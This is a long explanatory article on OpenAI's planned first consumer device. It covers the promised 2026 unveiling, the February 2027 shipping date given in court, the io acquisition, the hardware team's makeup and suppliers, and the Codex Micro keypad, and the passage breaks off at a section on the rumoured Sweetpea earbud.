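# OpenAI's First Consumer AI Device and Its Promised 2026 Debut

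## What did OpenAI say about its first device in January 2026?

On 19 January 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told an audience in Davos that the company was "on track" to unveil its first hardware device in the second half of the year. OpenAI had made its name in software. Its chatbot, ChatGPT, had 800 million weekly users that month, according to Shibu (2026) in *OpenAI Just Gave a Big Clue to What Its Secret Consumer Hardware*. The company had been openly preparing a device since May 2025, when it agreed to buy the hardware start-up io.

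Before Lehane, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jony Ive, a British-born designer, did most of the talking about the device. Ive joined Apple in 1992, played a central part in the iPhone and the iPad, and left in 2019 to found the design firm LoveFrom. He also co-founded io. LoveFrom now designs for OpenAI but remains independent.

Lehane was speaking to Axios reporter Ina Fried at Axios House, the news outlet's stage in Davos during the World Economic Forum. Axios (2026) disclosed that the chipmaker Qualcomm sponsored a set of conversations the same day, and Qualcomm's chief executive, Cristiano Amon, was among the speakers. When Fried asked Amon whether OpenAI's device would contain a Qualcomm chip, he said the two companies had been working together and left further details to OpenAI.

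Axios' *OpenAI aims to debut first device in 2026*, the first report of the interview, quotes Lehane only briefly. Lehane listed "devices" among the big things coming from OpenAI in 2026 and expected to have news "much later in the year". Lehane said OpenAI was "looking at something in the latter part" of 2026 and called that the "most likely" timeline, but added that "we will see how things advance". Lehane would not say whether the device was a pin, an earpiece or something else and, according to Axios, did not commit to its going on sale in 2026.

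The verb "unveil" is Axios' paraphrase, and the quoted phrase "something in the latter part" could mean either a stage presentation or a product in shops. There are still decent grounds for trusting the paraphrase, since Axios conducted the interview and specifically noted the lack of a commitment on sales. The video that announced OpenAI's purchase of io in May 2025 also carried the text "We look forward to sharing our work with you next year", which is closer to a promise to show a product than to sell one.

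"Most likely" means only that no other period looked likelier to Lehane, which is much weaker than a promise. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI teases hardware unveil this year* preserves what seems to be an earlier version of the Axios story, which called Lehane the company's "policy chief". An executive in that position is probably passing on an agreed company line rather than describing the device's development firsthand.

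The May 2025 video had already pointed to 2026, so the date was not very new either. In November 2025 Ive was vaguer, saying on stage that people would see the devices in "even less than" two years, which could have meant as late as the autumn of 2027. Lehane returned to 2026 and narrowed it to the second half of the year.

### Unveiling and shipping

Lehane's date, the second half of 2026, was for showing the device in public. Three weeks later, OpenAI told a federal court in a trademark case that the device would not ship to customers before the end of February 2027. Both statements can be true, because a company can present a finished design while it is still preparing to manufacture in volume. OpenAI could, for example, show the device in November and deliver it in March.

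Within days, much of the press, including Axios, had conflated the device's unveiling with its release. The headline in Axios's 20 January newsletter, Axios (2026), said OpenAI would debut the device in late 2026, though the text kept Lehane's caveats. On 23 January, Axios's *OpenAI's "secret" new device is coming. Here's what we know so far* reported that Lehane had said the device was "scheduled to be released" in the second half of the year, although he had given no new interview. The article's next sentence kept his "most likely" but applied it to a release.

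Other outlets took the same step at different points in their articles. Quartz opened with a plan to "reveal" the device and a few lines later called 2026 the "most likely" release date. Shibu's article for *Entrepreneur* says under the headline that OpenAI is on track to "announce" a device, but the summary just below says the company has scheduled it "for release later this year". HotHardware's *OpenAI's Mysterious Hardware Device Finally Has A Launch Timeframe* reported Lehane as saying that OpenAI was poised to bring the hardware to market. GMX's *OpenAI is 'on track to launch its debut physical device in 2026'* went furthest, putting the whole phrase in quotation marks in its headline, although Axios' report quotes only "on track".

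Some coverage distinguished more carefully between an unveiling and a release. 9to5Mac, a site that covers Apple, concluded in January that there might be no shipping hardware that year "but at least an unveiling". Android Central's *OpenAI's audio-first hardware product could launch this year, and I'm excited* suggested in its text that the device would be revealed in 2026 and generally available in 2027. In July, Fortune (2026) still correctly reported that the device had no release date and that its unveiling was set for the second half of the year.

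The confusion affected coverage of the court filing when it became public in February. A reader who believed that OpenAI had promised a 2026 release would naturally see February 2027 as a delay. 9to5Mac's *Jony Ive's AI hardware is delayed to 2027* reported that the company had "originally" scheduled a launch for 2026, although the same site had distinguished the unveiling from the release a month earlier. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Drops 'io' Branding for Planned AI Hardware* gave both the unveiling date and the shipping date but still described the shipping date as later than the first timeline, which is true but compares two different events.

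The two public dates are not evidence of a delay, because OpenAI had not publicly committed to selling anything in 2026. The project may still have been behind schedule. Quartz recalled 2025 reports of technical problems that could delay the device, and OpenAI may well have missed internal targets that it never published.

### Who called it "peaceful"

Lehane declined to describe the device at all in the Davos interview, though retellings sometimes have him promising one "simpler" and "quieter" than a phone. Each of the Axios reports credits Altman, not Lehane, with calling the device more "peaceful" than a smartphone and saying that its simplicity would shock people. Axios included those remarks as background directly above Lehane's refusal to go into specifics, so a hurried reader could easily mistake them for Lehane's.

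"Quieter" seems to have a different origin. It appears in heise online's *OpenAI*, which also attributes it to Altman. The article is an English version of a German one, which the publisher translated with technical assistance, so "peaceful" was most likely translated into German and then back into English as "quieter". The difference matters for a product that people expect to talk to, because a device could talk all day without irritating anyone and so be peaceful but not quiet.

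Altman gave the fullest account of what "peaceful" meant in November 2025, in a joint interview with Ive at a San Francisco event of Emerson Collective, the investment and philanthropy organisation founded by Laurene Powell Jobs, who asked the questions. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's first device is iPhone-level revolutionary*, recorded the comparison. Using current devices, Altman said, felt like walking through Times Square in New York amid "flashing lights in my face". The new one would feel like sitting in a beautiful cabin by a lake, enjoying "the peace and calm". (Quiroz-Gutierrez also wrote that the device would be "released" in less than two years, where Axios, covering the same event, wrote "unveiled". The muddle over dates is older than Davos.)

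Altman described a device that would use context from its owner's life to judge when to filter something out and when to ask for the owner's input. Trust would build over time, and the device would have "incredible contextual awareness of your whole life". The promised calm therefore depends on software holding back some interruptions, which it can do well only with a great deal of information about the owner. Altman said the project started by asking what it means for a thing to know everything its owner has ever thought about, read or said.

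The other theme was simplicity, which Ive and Altman both discussed. Axios' *Jony Ive, Sam Altman* (2025) reported that Ive said he loved solutions that "teeter on appearing almost naive in their simplicity" and sophisticated products that people use "almost without thought". Altman praised Ive for having "chipped away" at everything the device did not need, and called the design "so simple and beautiful and playful". Altman also described Ive's test for a design, which is right once people want to lick it or take a bite out of it. An earlier prototype that excited the team failed this test, but a later one passed.

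These descriptions are too general to show what kind of object the device is. MacRumors' *Jony Ive and Sam Altman Discuss AI Device That's Playful, Bite Worthy* (2025) listed them and noted that Ive and Altman had never explained in plain language what the product was. The descriptions do show that by November 2025 OpenAI had a prototype its chief executive was willing to praise in public, and that the company meant to sell it as relief from the smartphone.

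### Company statements, court filings and anonymous reports

Lehane's remarks and the November interview are company statements, and OpenAI is the best source on its own intentions. But a company loses nothing by being vague, and its executives are expected to sound enthusiastic. Altman and Ive (2025) announced the io deal at some length in *A letter from Sam & Jony* without naming a product, a feature or a date. In a video that OpenAI has since taken down, Altman called a prototype "the coolest piece of technology that the world will have ever seen". These statements are good evidence of what the company wanted people to expect. A limit that an executive volunteers, such as Lehane's on timing, deserves more weight than the praise because it works against the executive's interest in creating excitement.

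Court filings are more constrained, and several exist because iyO, an unrelated maker of audio devices, sued OpenAI over the name io. Witnesses in such cases often give evidence in written declarations. Under *28 U.S. Code § 1746*, a declaration signed as true under penalty of perjury has the same force as a sworn one, and prosecutors can charge a false one as perjury, according to the US Department of Justice's *Perjury Cases*. That risk has led to some of the plainest statements about the device on record. In *The techie who allegedly showed Sam Altman and Jony Ive a drawing*, O'Brien (2025) quoted Tang Tan, a co-founder of io, as saying the product was "not an in-ear device, nor a wearable device". Tan also said that the design was not final, so this was the plan as of mid-2025.

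Parties write court filings to support their side of a lawsuit. Tan's declaration distanced io's product from iyO's earpiece. *OpenAI Asks Injunction Hearing Delay, Says It Dropped 'Io' Name* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that the February 2026 filing containing the shipping date came with a request to postpone a hearing until January 2027. A distant shipping date made postponement look harmless. The date is also only a lower bound, so "not before the end of February 2027" would still be true if the device shipped in 2028.

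Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice president, had declared in the case that the company had decided not to use the name io for AI hardware. In April 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) barred OpenAI from using the name while the case continued. Judge Trina Thompson found Welinder's declaration insufficient because it stated only a present intention, while the law required OpenAI to make it "absolutely clear" that the conduct would not recur. She did not find that he had lied. The same caution should apply to a shipping date, so the filings are best read as strong evidence of what OpenAI planned on the day it filed and much weaker evidence of what it will do.

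Nearly everything specific about the product's shape and functions comes from unnamed sources, whose reports vary widely in quality. The Associated Press allows its reporters to use anonymous material only if it is information rather than opinion or speculation, is vital to the story and is unavailable on other terms, and it asks them to describe the source as specifically as they can. Readers can apply the same tests. The rumour of an earbud codenamed Sweetpea, which was circulating in the week of Lehane's interview, does badly on them because heise online traced it to a supply-chain leaker who goes by Smart Pikachu. Accounts of the earbud also conflicted. Shibu reported a processor able to run AI tasks on the device, while Axios reported reliance on the cloud. Fakes circulate as well, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's first AI device won't arrive until 2027* mentions a bogus Super Bowl item from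 that February.

Reports from newsrooms with their own sources inside a company deserve more credit, but most people read them second-hand. For example, MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) relays an article in which The Information, a technology news site, reported that a speaker would be released in early 2027. That timing fits the court filing, but the filing had been public for more than a week, so the match is only weak confirmation. Dozens of pages repeat the Davos timeline, but this is also weak confirmation because those that give a source lead back to one conversation between Lehane and Fried.

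## Did the device appear in the second half of 2026?

By 8 December 2026 OpenAI had neither unveiled nor shipped the consumer device that Lehane had called "on track" for the second half of the year. Mark Gurman of Bloomberg reported on 6 December that OpenAI would launch its first AI hardware in 2027, according to *OpenAI首款AI硬件曝光* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Webrazzi's *OpenAI'ın geliştirdiği yeni cihaz, yapay zeka ajanı Dots'u merkeze alabilir* (2026), published in Turkey a day after Gurman's report, also gave 2027. No outlet appears to have reported an unveiling, a teaser or a launch invitation in November or early December.

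The period Lehane gave ran to 31 December, though, so OpenAI still had about three weeks. The December reports do not settle whether it planned to unveil the device in that time. Webrazzi gave 2027 as the year OpenAI should put the device on the market. IT之家 used the Chinese verb 推出, which can mean either introducing a product or releasing it. Both articles probably draw on Gurman's reporting, so they amount to a single report that the device will come out in 2027. OpenAI had already said in court ten months earlier that it would not sell the device before then.

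### The public dates in order

OpenAI and its partners publicly indicated the device's timing at least seven times between May 2025 and July 2026. The table lists these indications and Bloomberg's two most relevant reports, along with the event each one concerned.

| When | Who | Timing given | Unveil or ship? | Position on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Video announcing the io purchase | Work to share "next year" | Unveil | Open until 31 December |
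| Mid-2025 | io, in court | "At least a year" from offering any goods | Ship | Consistent with events |
| November 2025 | Jony Ive, on stage | "Even less than" two years | Unclear | Open until November 2027 |
| January 2026 | Chris Lehane | Second half of 2026, "most likely" | Unveil | Open until 31 December |
| February 2026 | Peter Welinder, in a sworn declaration | Not before the end of February 2027 | Ship | Consistent with events |
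| June 2026 | Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief | By the end of 2026 | Unveil | Open until 31 December |
| July 2026 | Bloomberg, from unnamed sources | Unveiling in 2026, release in 2027 | Both | Both open |
| July 2026 | Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president | "Coming soon" | Unclear | Too vague to test |
| December 2026 | Mark Gurman of Bloomberg | 2027 | Probably ship | Open |

Welinder's date is the firmest of these. OpenAI gave it to the court on 9 February 2026, with the request for a postponement that Bloomberg Law reported. T3's *Sir Jony Ive's OpenAI device gets a tentative release date*, relying on a Business Insider report, quotes Welinder as saying the company's "first hardware device" would "not ship to customers before the end of February 2027".

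OpenAI also told the court that it had not created any packaging or marketing materials for the device, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's Jony Ive-Designed Device Delayed to 2027*. That is roughly what one would expect of a product more than a year from sale, so it is not a sign of trouble. The statement was also useful to OpenAI in a dispute over a name, because it meant the name had not been used on any packaging. The lack of marketing materials matters slightly more for the unveiling, which is itself marketing. OpenAI had apparently not begun that work in February, but it had more than ten months to do it.

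Reports can easily turn an earliest date into an expected one. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Barred From Using ‘io’ Name for Devices in Trademark Suit* (2026) described about a month after January 2027 as when OpenAI "says it may launch" its hardware. The only public statement from OpenAI's side that could set a deadline for sales is Ive's remark of November 2025, and only if he meant a release, as Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote, rather than an unveiling.

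Statements over the summer added little new information. Friar's "by the end of the year" and Lehane's "second half" have the same end date, although Friar's phrase sounds later. Brockman told the journalist Joanna Stern in a video interview that OpenAI was working on a "family of devices" that people would find useful in their daily lives. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Not just one* on 30 July that Brockman had described the devices as "coming soon" without giving a release timeline. "Coming soon" could mean an unveiling in the autumn of 2026 or a first delivery in the spring of 2027.

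Bloomberg reported in July that OpenAI was aiming to unveil a speaker in 2026 and release it in 2027, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker built to feel* (2026). Those dates match the ones Lehane and Welinder gave, but OpenAI has not confirmed that they were talking about the speaker, and a spokesperson declined to comment on it. In August, Bloomberg again reported a 2027 launch, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI prepares 'donut' size AI speaker for launch in 2027*.

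### Did anything slip?

These dates are all still compatible. New kinds of products often ship several months after they are unveiled. Apple, for example, showed the first iPhone in January 2007 and began selling it in June.

MacRumors nevertheless treated the court date as a delay in its February article, writing that OpenAI's "original stated goal" was to ship before the end of 2026. None of the public statements in the table includes that goal, so it may have been an internal target or another case of confusing unveiling with shipping.

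The court record contains better evidence of slippage. In mid-2025, while opposing iyO's first request for an injunction, io told the court that it was "at least a year away from offering any goods or services", a statement that 9to5Mac quoted and called carefully phrased. That put the earliest possible sale at around the middle of 2026. By February 2026 the earliest date was the end of February 2027, about eight months later. Both dates are minimums, so they do not contradict each other, and io's lawyers may have chosen "at least a year" because it was safe, not because anyone expected to be selling by then. The later date is what one would expect if the team hoped for late 2026 when io made the first statement and then changed its plan, but it does not prove that this happened.

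### Codex Micro, the hardware OpenAI did sell

OpenAI did put a piece of hardware on sale in the second half of 2026. On 15 July it opened orders for Codex Micro, a small $230 desktop keypad for people who use Codex, OpenAI's software for running coding agents (programs that write and change code with limited supervision). OpenAI designed the keypad with Work Louder, a small company that makes customisable keyboards and shortcut controllers. Axios' *OpenAI launches a keypad for AI agents* (2026) described the keypad as a limited edition, available only until it sold out.

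Codex Micro is a keypad that lets a programmer running several agents check the screen less often to see which have finished and which are waiting for an answer. According to OpenAI's product page, *Codex Micro* (2026), each agent has a key that lights up to show whether it is thinking, running, waiting or done. Other keys accept or reject an agent's work, start a new chat, or let the user talk to Codex while holding the key down. A dial changes how much reasoning the model does, and a joystick starts common jobs such as debugging an error or reviewing a proposed code change. The keypad has 13 mechanical switches and a touch sensor, and it connects to a Mac or Windows computer by Bluetooth or cable.

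Axios' reporter liked the idea of a lit key for each agent but worried that a user could press the approval button by accident and give an agent access it should not have. That is a drawback in a device meant to speed up approvals.

The first batch sold out in about 12 hours, Fortune (2026) reported. One keypad listed on eBay on 16 July sold for $1,250, but by 27 July the going price had fallen to around $450, almost twice what OpenAI charged. KNTS, in *OpenAI launches $230 Codex Micro to control AI agents*, described the sale as a preorder with an estimated shipping date of 24 July, eight days after that listing, so some of the early sellers were probably selling keypads they had not yet received. The Next Web's statement that the keypad reached customers the day after Bloomberg's speaker report therefore seems to confuse the start of orders with delivery. The quick sell-out is weak evidence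 of demand for OpenAI hardware in general, since a limited run for enthusiasts can sell out at a few hundred units or at many thousands.

Codex Micro does not seem to be the device Lehane promised, although it is OpenAI-branded hardware that appeared in the second half of 2026. Lehane was answering questions about the device Altman and Ive had been describing since 2025, a consumer product meant to offer some relief from the smartphone. Codex Micro is an accessory for programmers that does nothing useful without a computer. OpenAI credits the design to Work Louder, not Ive or LoveFrom. The pad appears in the list of box contents as a "Creator Micro", which suggests that it is a version of an existing Work Louder product.

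Axios also reported that the keypad was not the consumer device, and Fortune called it "completely separate" from the AI companion due the following year. Brockman's interview suggests the same, because in Gangwar's article about it, published two weeks after the keypad went on sale, OpenAI's devices were still "coming soon".

Taken literally, "first hardware device" in Welinder's declaration would refer to OpenAI's Codex Micro keypad, which shipped to buyers about seven months before the date he gave. He presumably meant the first device from the io team, because that was the product at issue in the trademark case. Anyone quoting the sentence after July 2026 needs to add that qualification.

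### DevDay and the autumn

OpenAI's next obvious opportunity was DevDay, its developer conference, on 29 September, but the main consumer launch that day was software. MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches Always-On 'Dots' Agents to Rival Meta's Muse* (2026) describes Dots as agents that work on a user's goals around the clock. Each can use a cloud computer with a web browser, connect to more than 4,000 apps and learn from the user's feedback.

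OpenAI does not appear to have shown the consumer device at DevDay. The evidence is indirect but fairly good. In December, IT之家 and Webrazzi were still relaying claims about the device's shape, which would not have been news if OpenAI had shown the device on stage in September. In a court filing on 14 October, part of the trade secrets dispute that Apple began in July, OpenAI accused a former employee of giving Apple sensitive data about what MacRumors' *OpenAI's First Devices* (2026) called an "unreleased product". The filing is weaker evidence than the December reports because "unreleased" could also describe a product that OpenAI had shown but not yet sold.

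Dots may still matter to the device. Gurman reported in December that OpenAI was building the hardware around it. IT之家 described Dots as a personality layer on top of ChatGPT's ability to operate a computer. With permission, a Dot can read its user's email and calendar, and it can shop for a user who lets ChatGPT's wallet feature manage their money. If Gurman is right, in September OpenAI released much of what the device is supposed to do, and people were using it on ordinary phones and computers while the hardware remained unseen. The unveiling would then be less of a surprise than Altman's descriptions had suggested, and OpenAI would have some months of experience with how people use the agent before it has to work in a new device.

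### The last three weeks of the year

By the time of Gurman's report, an unveiling before the end of December looked unlikely, but still quite possible. Because sales would not begin before March, a December event would bring OpenAI no Christmas orders, and the company could present the device closer to its release. Gurman had reported on the project in some detail and would probably have led with an imminent launch event had he known of one. Axios had also warned in July that Apple's lawsuit could disrupt the timetable.

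The lack of an invitation is weaker evidence against an unveiling than it would be for Apple, which likes to present products to an audience. OpenAI announced the io purchase with a letter and a video, and it could show the device the same way at any time. The trademark case could also reveal a new shipping date, since OpenAI had already used its shipping date once to argue about the case's timing. In her April order, Judge Thompson of the US District Court for the Northern District of California kept a case management conference scheduled for 17 December, with a joint statement due a week earlier.

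If the year ends without an unveiling, OpenAI will have missed the timing given in the 2025 video, Lehane's interview and Friar's statement. Missing Friar's would be the most awkward, because she gave it in June, when the company should have known its schedule much better than Lehane did in January. Lehane had said only "most likely", and the speakers in the video had said only that they looked forward to sharing some work. Welinder's date would not be affected, and a device first shown in January or February 2027 could still reach buyers that spring.

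## Who is building the device, and how did OpenAI get a hardware team?

OpenAI had never sold a device of its own when it agreed to buy io in May 2025. The purchase brought in about 55 people, and by July 2026 the hardware group had more than 400. Jony Ive, the best-known person on the project, never became an OpenAI employee.

### From a collaboration to a company

Altman and Ive wrote in their May 2025 letter that they had started working together two years earlier. Ive and his firm LoveFrom explored ideas with Altman and others at OpenAI, and some of the ideas became designs. According to the letter, it "became clear that our ambitions demanded an entirely new company". In 2024 Ive founded io with Tang Tan, Evans Hankey and Scott Cannon, who had all worked at Apple.

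The letter is promotional, but reporting from the time supports its basic account. In December, Gurman (2023) reported in *OpenAI calls in Apple’s iPhone design boss* that Altman and Ive were recruiting Tan, who was about to leave Apple, for a project to make AI devices. Tan was going to LoveFrom, so the project seems to have had its first senior engineer before a company was set up for it.

In the complaint that opened its trade secrets case in July, Apple (2026) says io was the "dedicated hardware vehicle for OpenAI" from its founding, whereas the letter describes a start-up that grew out of a friendship and later merged with OpenAI. Apple has a reason to prefer its version, because it wants the court to treat io and OpenAI as a single business. But OpenAI owned part of io well before it bought the rest, so io was never entirely separate from OpenAI.

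### What OpenAI paid

The letter does not mention a price. The usual figure of nearly $6.5 billion comes from press reports such as Waters (2025), *OpenAI to Acquire Io, Plans Consumer AI Hardware Push*, which calls the deal OpenAI's largest up to then. ChannelNews' *OpenAI Acquires Jony Ive’s AI Hardware Startup in $6.5 Billion Deal* adds that OpenAI already held 23% of io under an earlier agreement and so paid about $5 billion in stock for the rest, which is consistent with the $6.5 billion total. Herrera (2026), *Apple accuses OpenAI, and former design star Jony Ive’s io Products firm*, gives a slightly lower total of $6.4 billion.

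OpenAI did not initially disclose how it would pay, according to Engadget's *OpenAI buys Jony Ive's design startup for $6.5 billion*, which cited The Wall Street Journal's report that the deal was all stock. Paying in stock let OpenAI keep its cash and tied the sellers' reward to the company's later value. A funding round in early 2026 valued OpenAI at $852 billion, so the sellers' shares are probably worth more now than when they agreed to sell.

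The $6.5 billion price was steep for a company with nothing on sale. It works out to about $118 million for each of the 55 people OpenAI was hiring, and Ive was not one of them. A month before the announcement, according to Pixel Envy's *Jony Ive’s ‘io’ Acquired by OpenAI; Ive to Remain as Designer*, The Information had reported that OpenAI was considering buying io for around $500 million. That report may have been wrong or may have described a different kind of deal. OpenAI has not publicly explained how it arrived at the price.

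OpenAI announced the purchase on 21 May 2025. A 9 July update to the letter said that the io team "has officially merged with OpenAI". This is the best public evidence of when the deal closed, although it may have closed slightly earlier. The three founders other than Ive became OpenAI employees, along with about 50 engineers, designers and researchers. OpenAI has since dropped io as a product name, but the legal entity survives as io Products, LLC. The chief executive of io Products is Brendan Herron, who has worked for OpenAI since 2023, according to Apple's complaint.

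### Who decides what

The July update also said that Ive and LoveFrom "remain independent" and had taken on "deep design and creative responsibilities across OpenAI". Capital Brief's *OpenAI buys Jony Ive’s io with plans for AI devices*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported more specifically that LoveFrom would oversee the design of all OpenAI's software and hardware. If so, an outside firm has a say in how ChatGPT looks. The Codex Micro keypad seems to be an exception to LoveFrom's oversight.

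Herrera (2026), in *Sam Altman and Jony Ive formed a dream team to reinvent hardware*, describes the former io team as OpenAI's hardware group, made up of full-time OpenAI staff. The group works in io's original building in Jackson Square, across San Francisco from OpenAI's headquarters in Mission Bay. Ive leads the device project from outside the company while still running LoveFrom, which supplies the design.

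MacRumors, citing The Information, reported in February 2026 that Ive makes the final decision on almost every design choice. Hankey leads industrial design, which covers a product's shape, materials and feel. OpenAI's own engineers then have to turn LoveFrom's designs into a working product that a factory can make. Tan oversees those engineers as chief hardware officer.

Altman is Tan's boss. Quartz (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the consumer-hardware division answers directly to Altman, bypassing the rest of the organisation, and that people at OpenAI compare it to an independent start-up inside the company. If Ive wanted a shape that Tan thought too difficult to manufacture, Altman would be the obvious person to decide, since he is also, in effect, Ive's client.

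This is an odd arrangement for a hardware company. Ive did his best-known work as an Apple employee, when designers and engineers worked under the same chief executive. At OpenAI, he has the last word on design but works for a different firm from the people who have to deliver the product. The February report said that OpenAI employees had complained about LoveFrom's secrecy and about how long it took to revise designs. Both could delay the device, because engineers cannot finish fitting a battery or an antenna into a case whose shape may still change.

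The complaints are anonymous and most readers know them only second-hand, and it is unclear from them how serious the problem was. Engineers at many companies complain about designers. The boundary may also be less strict in daily work than on paper. When the interface designer Janum Trivedi joined in January 2026, the announcement that 9to5Mac quoted described a joint "[OpenAI] × LoveFrom design team".

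### The leaders and what they did at Apple

Tan spent more than 24 years at Apple, where he rose from product designer to vice president of product design for the iPhone and the Apple Watch. Product design at Apple is largely an engineering job. Its staff work out how to fit the components inside the form that the industrial designers want, so Tan is now doing something close to his old job, for the same designer. He is also a defendant in Apple's lawsuit. OpenAI defended him in a public reply to the suit, *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), as someone "widely known as one of the most innovative leaders" at Apple.

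Hankey, an io founder, took over Ive's design role at Apple, according to Tom's Hardware, and now leads industrial design on a project where Ive has the final say. Cannon is the least prominent founder. MacRumors lists Cannon among the former Apple employees working on OpenAI's hardware but doesn't give a specialty.

The most senior of the later recruits is Paul Meade, whose departure from Apple became public in June 2026. According to UploadVR's *Apple's Vision Pro & Glasses Hardware Chief Leaves For OpenAI*, Meade joined Apple in 2010 as a manager on the iPad and took over iPhone programme management in 2012, which involves keeping a product's teams on schedule. Meade moved to the virtual and augmented reality group in 2017, and by 2019 was leading hardware engineering for the headset that became the Vision Pro. At the time of the move to OpenAI, Meade ran hardware for Apple's headsets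 and planned smart glasses.

Ive's reputation may have helped to attract Meade, but MacRumors' *Apple Loses Another Top Executive to OpenAI* (2026) attributed the departure to changes at the top of Apple, where John Ternus was preparing to become chief executive and Johny Srouji was taking over as chief hardware officer. The reorganisation had upset several hardware executives at a time when OpenAI was hiring.

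Meade probably had little influence on the first device's basic design. In July a source familiar with OpenAI's plans told Fortune that the design was final, though work on a wider family of devices continued. Meade's experience with headsets and glasses would be more useful for those later products, while experience with iPhone schedules could help get the first device through production. OpenAI has not said whether Meade is working on the first device or the later ones.

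Trivedi worked on software at Apple, including SpringBoard, the program that runs the home screen on iPhones and iPads, and built features that let iPad users put two apps side by side and drag material between them. That work was for touchscreens, but reports describe OpenAI's first device as having no screen. Trivedi might be working on a companion phone app or a later product, but this is guesswork.

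### How many people came from Apple?

Two sources gave figures of more than 400 in July 2026, but the figures cover different groups. Apple's complaint, filed on 10 July, said that over four hundred former Apple employees worked at OpenAI. That count covers the whole company, so it could include people who left Apple years ago and have never worked on hardware. Twelve days later, Herrera's feature put the hardware group at more than 400 people, regardless of where they had worked before. Neither source claims that the hardware team consists entirely of people from Apple.

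Earlier counts are much smaller. iClarified's *OpenAI and Jony Ive Struggle With Technical Issues on Secretive AI Device*, relaying the Financial Times, said that the io purchase brought in more than 20 former Apple hardware employees and that OpenAI had since recruited at least a dozen more Apple device specialists. OpenAI had also hired from the teams behind Meta's Quest headsets and smart glasses. The Information, in *OpenAI Raids Apple for Hardware Talent, Manufacturing Partners*, found that the recruits came from Apple's design, manufacturing and supply-chain teams and from its AI researchers. That article drew on ten current and former Apple employees and a review of LinkedIn profiles, so it is better sourced than most claims about the project.

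By February 2026 more than 200 people were working on devices, according to one person with knowledge of the plans cited in The Information's *OpenAI Plans to Price Smart Speaker at $200 to $300*. If that figure and Fortune's are both right and count the same kind of staff, the team roughly doubled in five months, which would fit a project moving from design towards production.

Apple's complaint does not explain how the company arrived at its number. Apple has an interest in making the number look large, but it is also well placed to know who used to work for it, and the figure is plausible for a company of OpenAI's size. Apple alleges that OpenAI used the hiring to obtain trade secrets, which OpenAI denies. The complaint does not treat the hiring itself as wrongful.

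### Who will manufacture it?

OpenAI does not appear to have named a manufacturer for the device. The best-supported candidate is Luxshare, a Chinese company that builds products to other firms' designs. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was working with Luxshare and that final assembly might take place outside China. OpenAI and LoveFrom declined to comment. The Information separately reported that OpenAI had begun using the network of Chinese suppliers that Apple spent decades developing.

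The evidence that Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, will make the device is weaker than it looks. One source is the leaker Smart Pikachu, who said Foxconn would make the rumoured Sweetpea earbud, according to heise online. The other is Apple's complaint, which states that in 2025 OpenAI "announced a partnership with Foxconn" for its own production and engaged Luxshare and Goertek for components. A court document carries some weight, but Apple was giving background about another company's business. In a footnote, Apple cites Altman and Ive's letter, which names no manufacturer, and an article on a trade news site. OpenAI did announce a partnership with Foxconn in November 2025, but it was for data-centre equipment.

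Qualcomm's chief executive, Cristiano Amon, is the only supplier executive known to have spoken on the record about working with OpenAI. His remark to Axios in Davos confirms that the companies work together, but not that this device contains a Qualcomm chip. Sherwood News has reported that OpenAI was working to build an American supply chain for its hardware, which could be used instead of the Chinese suppliers or in addition to them.

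Apple's suppliers are attractive partners for OpenAI because they already know how to make small, precise devices in huge numbers. But a factory that depends on Apple for much of its income has good reason to be careful about how it helps a company Apple is suing.

### Disagreement over the hardware effort

The headline of Fortune's July feature put the hardware team at the centre of "a battle for OpenAI’s future". The article describes a battle with Apple in court and with rivals in the market, but not a split inside the company. The arguments about whether OpenAI should be making hardware come from Fortune's reporters and an outside analyst.

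Herrera's feature argues in favour of the device on the grounds that OpenAI no longer has an undisputed lead in language models and needs another way to keep its users. Someone who owns an OpenAI device has a reason to keep using OpenAI's models even when a competitor's are just as good, and no rival can cut off OpenAI's access to that person. Anshel Sag, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told the magazine that OpenAI was "being forced to build hardware" because hardware gives the company more control over the user's experience.

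The objections are mostly about execution. OpenAI has no track record in consumer devices, and it is entering a new category in which start-ups have already lost investors hundreds of millions of dollars. The feature also warned that dividing the work among several teams and organisations could cause clashes. Sag thought the hardest part would be making something "compelling enough to get people to actually buy it". One can accept the strategic argument and still doubt the product, because a device ties customers to OpenAI only if they want to keep using it.

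Other reports suggest some unease inside OpenAI. Late in 2025, Altman discussed spinning off the robotics and consumer-hardware divisions so that each could raise outside money and operate more independently, according to Quartz's account of the Wall Street Journal report. The idea failed partly because OpenAI concluded that it would probably still have to include the new companies on its balance sheet, so investors would have seen much the same combined finances as before. OpenAI may return to the plan, perhaps with a parent company like Google's Alphabet.

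The spin-off discussions show that OpenAI's leaders were unsure whether an expensive, speculative product belonged on the same books as ChatGPT, particularly with a stock market listing in view. The discussions are not necessarily a sign that they opposed building hardware, since Altman may have wanted to give the division more money than OpenAI could comfortably spare.

In March 2026 Fidji Simo, then one of OpenAI's most senior executives, told staff that the company would concentrate on its core business and not be "distracted by side quests", according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026), published the following month. Axios did not report that Simo counted the device as a side quest, and the hardware division did not answer to her. Soon after the remark, Simo announced that OpenAI was buying a talk show, so the term evidently did not cover every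 project outside the core business.

OpenAI's spending decisions are probably a better guide than the remark. By May it had shut down its separate Sora video app and narrowed its product strategy towards coding tools and business customers. But the hardware group kept growing, and in June it hired Meade.

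## Was the first device going to be an earbud?

The first device probably wasn't going to be an earbud, although OpenAI may well have been working on one. In the week of Lehane's Davos interview, the most detailed public description of the device was of an audio wearable codenamed Sweetpea. Nearly all of that detail came from one pseudonymous X account, and io had already told a court that its first product would be something else.

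### Where the Sweetpea story came from

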